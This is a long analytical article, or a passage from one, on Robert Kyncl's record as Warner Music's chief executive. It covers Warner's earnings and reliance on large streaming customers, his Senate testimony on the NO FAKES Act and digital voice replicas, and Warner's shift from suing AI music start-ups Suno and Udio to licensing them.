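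The doubling of net income exaggerates the improvement, because restructuring costs had reduced the previous year's profit. Warner's preferred measure of operating profit, which excludes those costs, rose by about $330 million, or 23 percent, to $1.770 billion. If the cost savings added the promised 1.5 to 2 percentage points to the margin, they account for roughly $110 million to $150 million of the increase. Kyncl can take credit for this part, since he ordered the cuts.

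His contribution to revenue is harder to judge. Warner's revenue was about $5.92 billion in Cooper's last full financial year, which ended in September 2022. Annual revenue has since grown by 26 percent, or just under 6 percent a year, and almost half of the increase came in the latest year. Growth looks stronger in the quarterly figures. Revenue in the latest quarter was at least a third higher than the $1.497 billion Country Aircheck reports for July to September 2022.

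Some of the recent growth would probably have happened under any chief executive. Spotify's price rises benefit every large record company, and Universal Music Group (2026), which is roughly twice Warner's size, also reported faster subscription growth in July to September 2026. A weaker dollar helped too, and without exchange-rate effects Warner's revenue grew 8.9 percent over the year. AI licences explain little of the growth, since Warner expected them to start contributing in the following financial year.

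Better contracts and a larger market share are stronger evidence in Kyncl's favor. Warner's subscription streaming revenue grew 14.8 percent to $3.017 billion, helped by contractual minimums negotiated under him. He told analysts that the gains in market share were "broad-based, durable and overwhelmingly organic", although he said Asia-Pacific had not gained share in the latest quarter. But market share also depends on hits. Bruno Mars, one of Warner's top sellers in 2026, was a star long before Kyncl arrived, and the label heads and their teams sign and develop new artists.

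From the end of 2022 to September 2025, Warner's shares returned about 3 percent including dividends, compared with 81 percent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The starting date matters because Warner's shares had jumped in the last three months of 2022. Measured from the end of September 2022, soon after Warner announced Kyncl's appointment, they returned 56 percent, compared with 96 percent for the index. Neither comparison includes the following year, which was much stronger.

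### YouTube as a customer

Kyncl's former employer is now one of Warner's largest customers. YouTube supplied 14 percent of Warner's revenue in the year to September 2026, which works out as follows:

$7.437 billion × 0.14 = $1.04 billion

Warner rounds its percentages, so the true figure could be from about $1.00 billion to $1.08 billion. A year earlier, YouTube's share was 12 percent, or about $805 million. Warner alone now receives about as much from YouTube as Kyncl said the entire music industry earned from YouTube's advertising in 2016, although Warner's figure also includes subscription revenue.

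Warner does not explain the increase or break the money down into advertising and subscriptions. YouTube's subscription business has been growing, and per-subscriber minimums would raise Warner's income from it, but advertising has no such guarantee. Kyncl's knowledge of how YouTube negotiates may also have helped, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Spotify provides even more of Warner's revenue, at 21 percent, while Apple provides 10 percent. Together the three companies provide about 45 percent, up from 40 percent in 2022. Boles argues that this weakens Warner in negotiations, because it could lose a fifth of its revenue while Spotify would lose "one catalogue among millions". That understates Warner's position, since few subscribers would happily pay for a service without Bruno Mars, Dua Lipa or Fleetwood Mac. But a long dispute would be expensive for Warner, and its contracts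 with streaming services generally last only one to three years. In November 2026 it was negotiating renewals with several large services, including Spotify.

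## How AI became part of Kyncl's public agenda

In April 2023, soon after Kyncl took sole charge of Warner, an anonymous musician known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI imitations of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. It spread quickly on TikTok and the streaming services. Universal, which released both singers' records, objected, and the platforms removed the song within days.

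Universal's legal position was weaker than the quick removal suggests. Copyright does not cover a singer's voice, and Ghostwriter had made a new song and a new recording. The US Copyright Act lets people imitate the sounds of an existing recording as closely as they like, provided they do not copy the recording itself. After Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler, a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that nobody can copyright a voice, but it let Midler sue under California law for the misuse of her identity. Other states have their own versions of this right, usually called the right of publicity, and they vary considerably. YouTube reportedly took down "Heart on My Sleeve" because it contained a short sample of an existing recording. Without the sample, Universal would have had no obvious copyright claim over the finished song.

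At the Code Conference that September, and elsewhere during 2023, Kyncl argued that the music industry should work with AI because nobody could stop it. He did not call for a ban, but he said that artists should have a choice about taking part and that the platforms distributing AI music should take responsibility for it. His example was Content ID, which had turned unauthorised uploads on YouTube into income for copyright owners.

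The comparison is imperfect because Content ID pays whoever owns the copyright in a song or recording, and nobody owns a copyright in Drake's voice. For singers to be paid for voice clones in the same way, they would first need a legal right to their voices that platforms had to respect.

### The Senate hearing of April 2024

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 April 2024, Kyncl asked for a legal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The hearing was on a draft of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law that would give people this right. In his written testimony, he listed four requirements: consent, monetisation, attribution and provenance.

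Kyncl used "consent" to mean that developers would need permission to train a model on a person's name, likeness or voice, or to generate output from them. "Monetisation" meant that the person could charge a freely negotiated price for this permission. Because people cannot refuse or charge for uses they don't know about, Kyncl wanted developers to label and watermark AI output, and distribution platforms to recognise the marks (attribution). He also wanted developers to keep detailed public records of their training material (provenance).

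He asked for three things in the law. The first was an enforceable intellectual property right for each person in their name, likeness and voice, which they could license, withhold or defend in court. The term "intellectual property" matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over users' posts, but not from intellectual property claims. Courts have disagreed about whether state publicity rights count as intellectual property under Section 230, and a federal right would settle the question.

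Kyncl also wanted the law to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech without adding exceptions that the Constitution does not require. He wanted "meaningful consequences" for AI developers and platforms that knowingly facilitate violations. Six years earlier, when he was a YouTube executive rather than the head of a music company, he had campaigned against a European rule that made platforms liable for users' uploads. The two positions are compatible, since a platform does not "knowingly" facilitate a violation it is unaware of.

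### Is a faked voice free speech?

Kyncl told the senators that AI can make people say things they never said and do not believe. "That's not freedom of speech," he said. Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), a record of the hearing, shows that three other witnesses thought the matter was harder.

Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, agreed that Congress could ban replicas used for fraud or misleading advertising. But the draft also covered political messages, news and entertainment that misled nobody. The government would have to show that the draft restricted no more of this speech than necessary. Ramsey thought it was too broad and vague to pass that test, but she believed a revised version could.

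Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, cited *Forrest Gump*, in which Tom Hanks's character talks to Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The film-makers did not need permission from the presidents' heirs. Sheffner said requiring permission would let heirs censor portrayals they disliked. He wanted the law to cover only replicas that replace performances by living performers, and argued that existing laws on fraud, defamation and publicity rights already dealt with many other harms.

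Graham Davies, who represented music streaming companies, was more concerned with who would be liable. A streaming service receives a finished recording from a label or distributor and cannot tell whether the singer agreed to it. He wanted the law to target the people who make and first release deceptive replicas.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, gave the fullest reply. He said courts already weigh free speech against the rights of the person depicted, and he wanted them to keep doing so case by case, without exemptions for whole categories of work. During a vote on a contract he had negotiated, someone had posted a deepfake of him urging members to reject it. The deepfake misled tens of thousands of people, and no federal law gave him a right to have it removed. Senator Chris Coons, the draft's lead author, pointed out that the draft already exempted parody and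 satire. Kyncl warned against "loopholes that create more victims". His use of "knowingly" partly addresses Davies's point, because a service that could not have known about a fake would not be liable under that standard.

Kyncl's line about free speech fits the Crabtree-Ireland deepfake, whose maker wanted to deceive voters, but not *Forrest Gump*, whose audience knows that Kennedy never met Forrest. Screenwriters and comedians put words in real people's mouths all the time, and the First Amendment protects much of what they write. Banning only deception would avoid this problem but miss a case that matters a great deal to Warner. An openly labelled AI "Drake" song fools nobody and could still take work from Drake. Ramsey suggested separate rules for deceptive impersonation, sexual deepfakes and replicas that substitute for a performance, which seems better than treating every faked voice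 alike.

### The NO FAKES Act in December 2026

In 2024, Kyncl urged Congress to pass a law, but the NO FAKES Act is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024, reintroduced it in 2025, and introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* recounts.

The 2026 bill would give people an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, though Kyncl had asked for it to cover names as well. It would ban distributing unauthorised deepfakes and products designed primarily to make them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove a deepfake could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other uses, and lets people contest a removal, as Ramsey had recommended.

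Ramsey had also warned that a broad licence could give someone else control of a person's identity. Young singers signing record contracts face this risk. Under the 2026 bill, a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than 10 years during the person's life, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*.

YouTube and TikTok support the bill, and more than 16,000 people signed a SAG-AFTRA letter in favour of it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it another layer of internet censorship. The worry about excessive removal is plausible, because a platform loses little by taking down a lawful parody but risks a large penalty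 by leaving up an unlawful replica. The right to contest a removal may not help much, judging by YouTube's Content ID system, where few uploaders dispute claims even though those who do usually win.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although Ted Cruz and three other senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

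### From suing Suno and Udio to licensing them

The NO FAKES Act would not settle whether developers need permission to train on recordings. Warner, Universal and Sony took that question to court in June 2024 by suing Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose software generates complete songs from short descriptions. The record companies claimed that both had copied their recordings to train AI models, a claim that does not depend on whether the resulting songs sound like anyone in particular.

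Suno and Udio replied that training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In fair use cases, courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In September 2026, Suno admitted in court that it had taken audio from YouTube for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

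By then Warner had settled with both companies. It announced its agreement with Udio on 19 November 2025, and Kyncl published a blog post the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely* summarised his policy as "legislate, litigate, license". Warner would work only with AI companies that used licensed models, paid properly for music and gave artists control over their name, image, likeness and voice. On an earnings call the next day, he said generative AI "is not going away", as The Stack's *Warner Music wants to get ahead of the AI curve* reported.

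Warner settled with Suno later that month. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones, stop free users from downloading songs and limit downloads by paying users. It also bought Songkick, Warner's concert listings service. Warner reportedly received shares in Suno as well, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*. If so, Warner gains when Suno rises in value, even if the licence earns Warner's artists little. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026.

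Suno released the new models, v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones. It developed v6 with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, which Kyncl had once considered buying. Suno said it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on data about which of two generated versions its users preferred. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno still blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

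This falls short of what Kyncl asked of AI developers in 2024. Suno has promised watermarks, in line with his request for attribution. But he also wanted public records of training material, and according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Suno did not disclose which catalogues it had used or how much music they contained. Warner presumably knows, since it chose the music it handed over, but artists have no public list that would show whether their albums are in the model.

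### What artists agree to and how they are paid

When Warner announced the Suno deal, Kyncl promised an opt-in that would cover compositions as well as a person's name, image, likeness and voice. A singer therefore has to agree before Suno offers songs in her voice, and a songwriter has to agree before users can remix his song.

Warner does not, however, need each artist's consent to license recordings for AI training, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal*. Warner usually controls the recordings, which is presumably why it believes it can decide alone. Music creators' organisations in the United States and Britain say that artists should have to opt in to any use of their music by generative AI.

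Kyncl's testimony gives the critics some support. He told the Senate that using a person's voice to train an AI model requires consent, and a vocal recording contains a voice. He may have meant only training a model to reproduce a particular singer's voice, which Suno does not currently offer. Even on that reading, a Warner singer can refuse to let Suno imitate her but may be unable to stop it from training on her records. Believe's arrangement looks more generous because Suno is adding music from "participating" artists and labels. But Believe is mainly a distributor, so it may have had to ask them.

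Suno has shared part of its revenue since v6 launched with its partners, who decide how to divide it. Kyncl told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the money from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Neither company has published a formula for dividing the money. A streaming service can count how often people play each recording, but a new song from Suno draws on patterns learned from many recordings. Warner could divide the money equally, by the number of tracks supplied or by each artist's popularity elsewhere, and each method would favour different people.

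Suno also plans products built around individual artists, who would opt in and be paid for taking part. It had no payment structure for these products when v6 launched. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and style of his songs on Suno. He told Axios that this kind of listening could benefit artists if someone found a way to charge for it.

The sums are still modest for a company of Warner's size. Suno's annualized revenue was more than $300 million in February 2026. Even if Warner received all of it, that would be about 4 percent of Warner's revenue.

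On 1 September 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August and says it does not intend to settle. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won a copyright case against Suno on 31 July.

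### Why Universal and Sony are still suing Suno

Universal and Sony also license music to AI companies, though neither has followed Warner into a deal with Suno. Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025) reported that both had signed with Klay, a start-up planning a streaming service that lets users remake songs. Universal settled with Udio a month before Warner did. Sony is still suing Udio for $4.5 billion over 30,000 songs, or $150,000 per song, the maximum statutory damages under US law for wilful infringement.

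Universal and Warner also agree about the use of artists' voices. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy* reports that Grainge, Universal's chief executive, told staff in October 2025 that the company would not license models that use an artist's voice without consent. The two companies disagree about what users may do with the songs they generate. Universal favours a "walled garden", in which AI songs cannot leave the service, and Udio now works this way. Suno lets paying users download their songs and release them elsewhere.

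Kyncl defended his choice on Semafor's *Mixed Signals* podcast in August 2026. If a service has a large audience and is willing to move to licensed models, he said, "in my opinion, you embrace it". He argued that users do not care about the lawsuits, and that if the record companies closed Suno, people might move to an unlicensed open-source model somewhere the industry could not reach. He recalled that the music business had once sued YouTube too, and that the two sides later made billions of dollars together. He called AI "UGC on steroids" (user-generated content), but accepted that it needed stricter limits because it changes the music itself.

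YouTube's history partly supports him, since Warner gained little by withdrawing its music in 2008. But the record companies remained unhappy with what YouTube paid, and a company that licenses early may again accept a low price for a service that later becomes very large. Warner's reported shares in Suno would give it some protection against this.

On the podcast, Kyncl said he was more worried about large amounts of average AI music that people play in the background. Because payments depend on shares of listening, such tracks can reduce what human artists earn without copying any of them. In the invented example described earlier, a service pays Warner $1 million a month for 20 percent of listening. If AI tracks took a tenth of all listening and every other owner's share shrank by the same proportion, Warner's share would fall to 18 percent and its payment to $900,000. Kyncl said his negotiations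 with streaming services focused on this problem.

Universal's walled garden deals with the problem directly by keeping songs made on Udio from leaving the platform and competing on Spotify. Warner's deal with Suno only limits downloads, so songs can still leave the platform, and some can now reach the streaming services through Believe. Kyncl has therefore licensed a company whose users may add to the background music he is worried about, and he needs the streaming services to agree to terms that protect Warner's share.

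### Kyncl's latest statements

Kyncl has publicly presented AI mainly as a source of growth. In March 2026, after an analyst warned that music companies were particularly exposed to AI-generated content, he told shareholders that AI could increase Warner's value, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl tells WMG shareholders AI is music's next growth engine*.

In his September note to staff, Kyncl described the Suno money as the first that Warner's artists would earn from people creating music as well as listening to it. He expected more from Udio, Klay, Stability and Spotify as they introduced their own AI tools for fans. He wrote that licensing was the "most effective lever" for protecting artists, but that legislation and lawsuits still mattered. The previous month, Warner and Sony had sued the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of one of the largest "ongoing thefts of intellectual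 property in history", Axios reported.

Kyncl is due to give a keynote on 6 January 2027 at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. The Consumer Technology Association, which organises the show, says in *Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl To Cover The Future of Music* that he will be the first head of a music company to give an official keynote there and will preview "music's next chapter of creation and interactivity".
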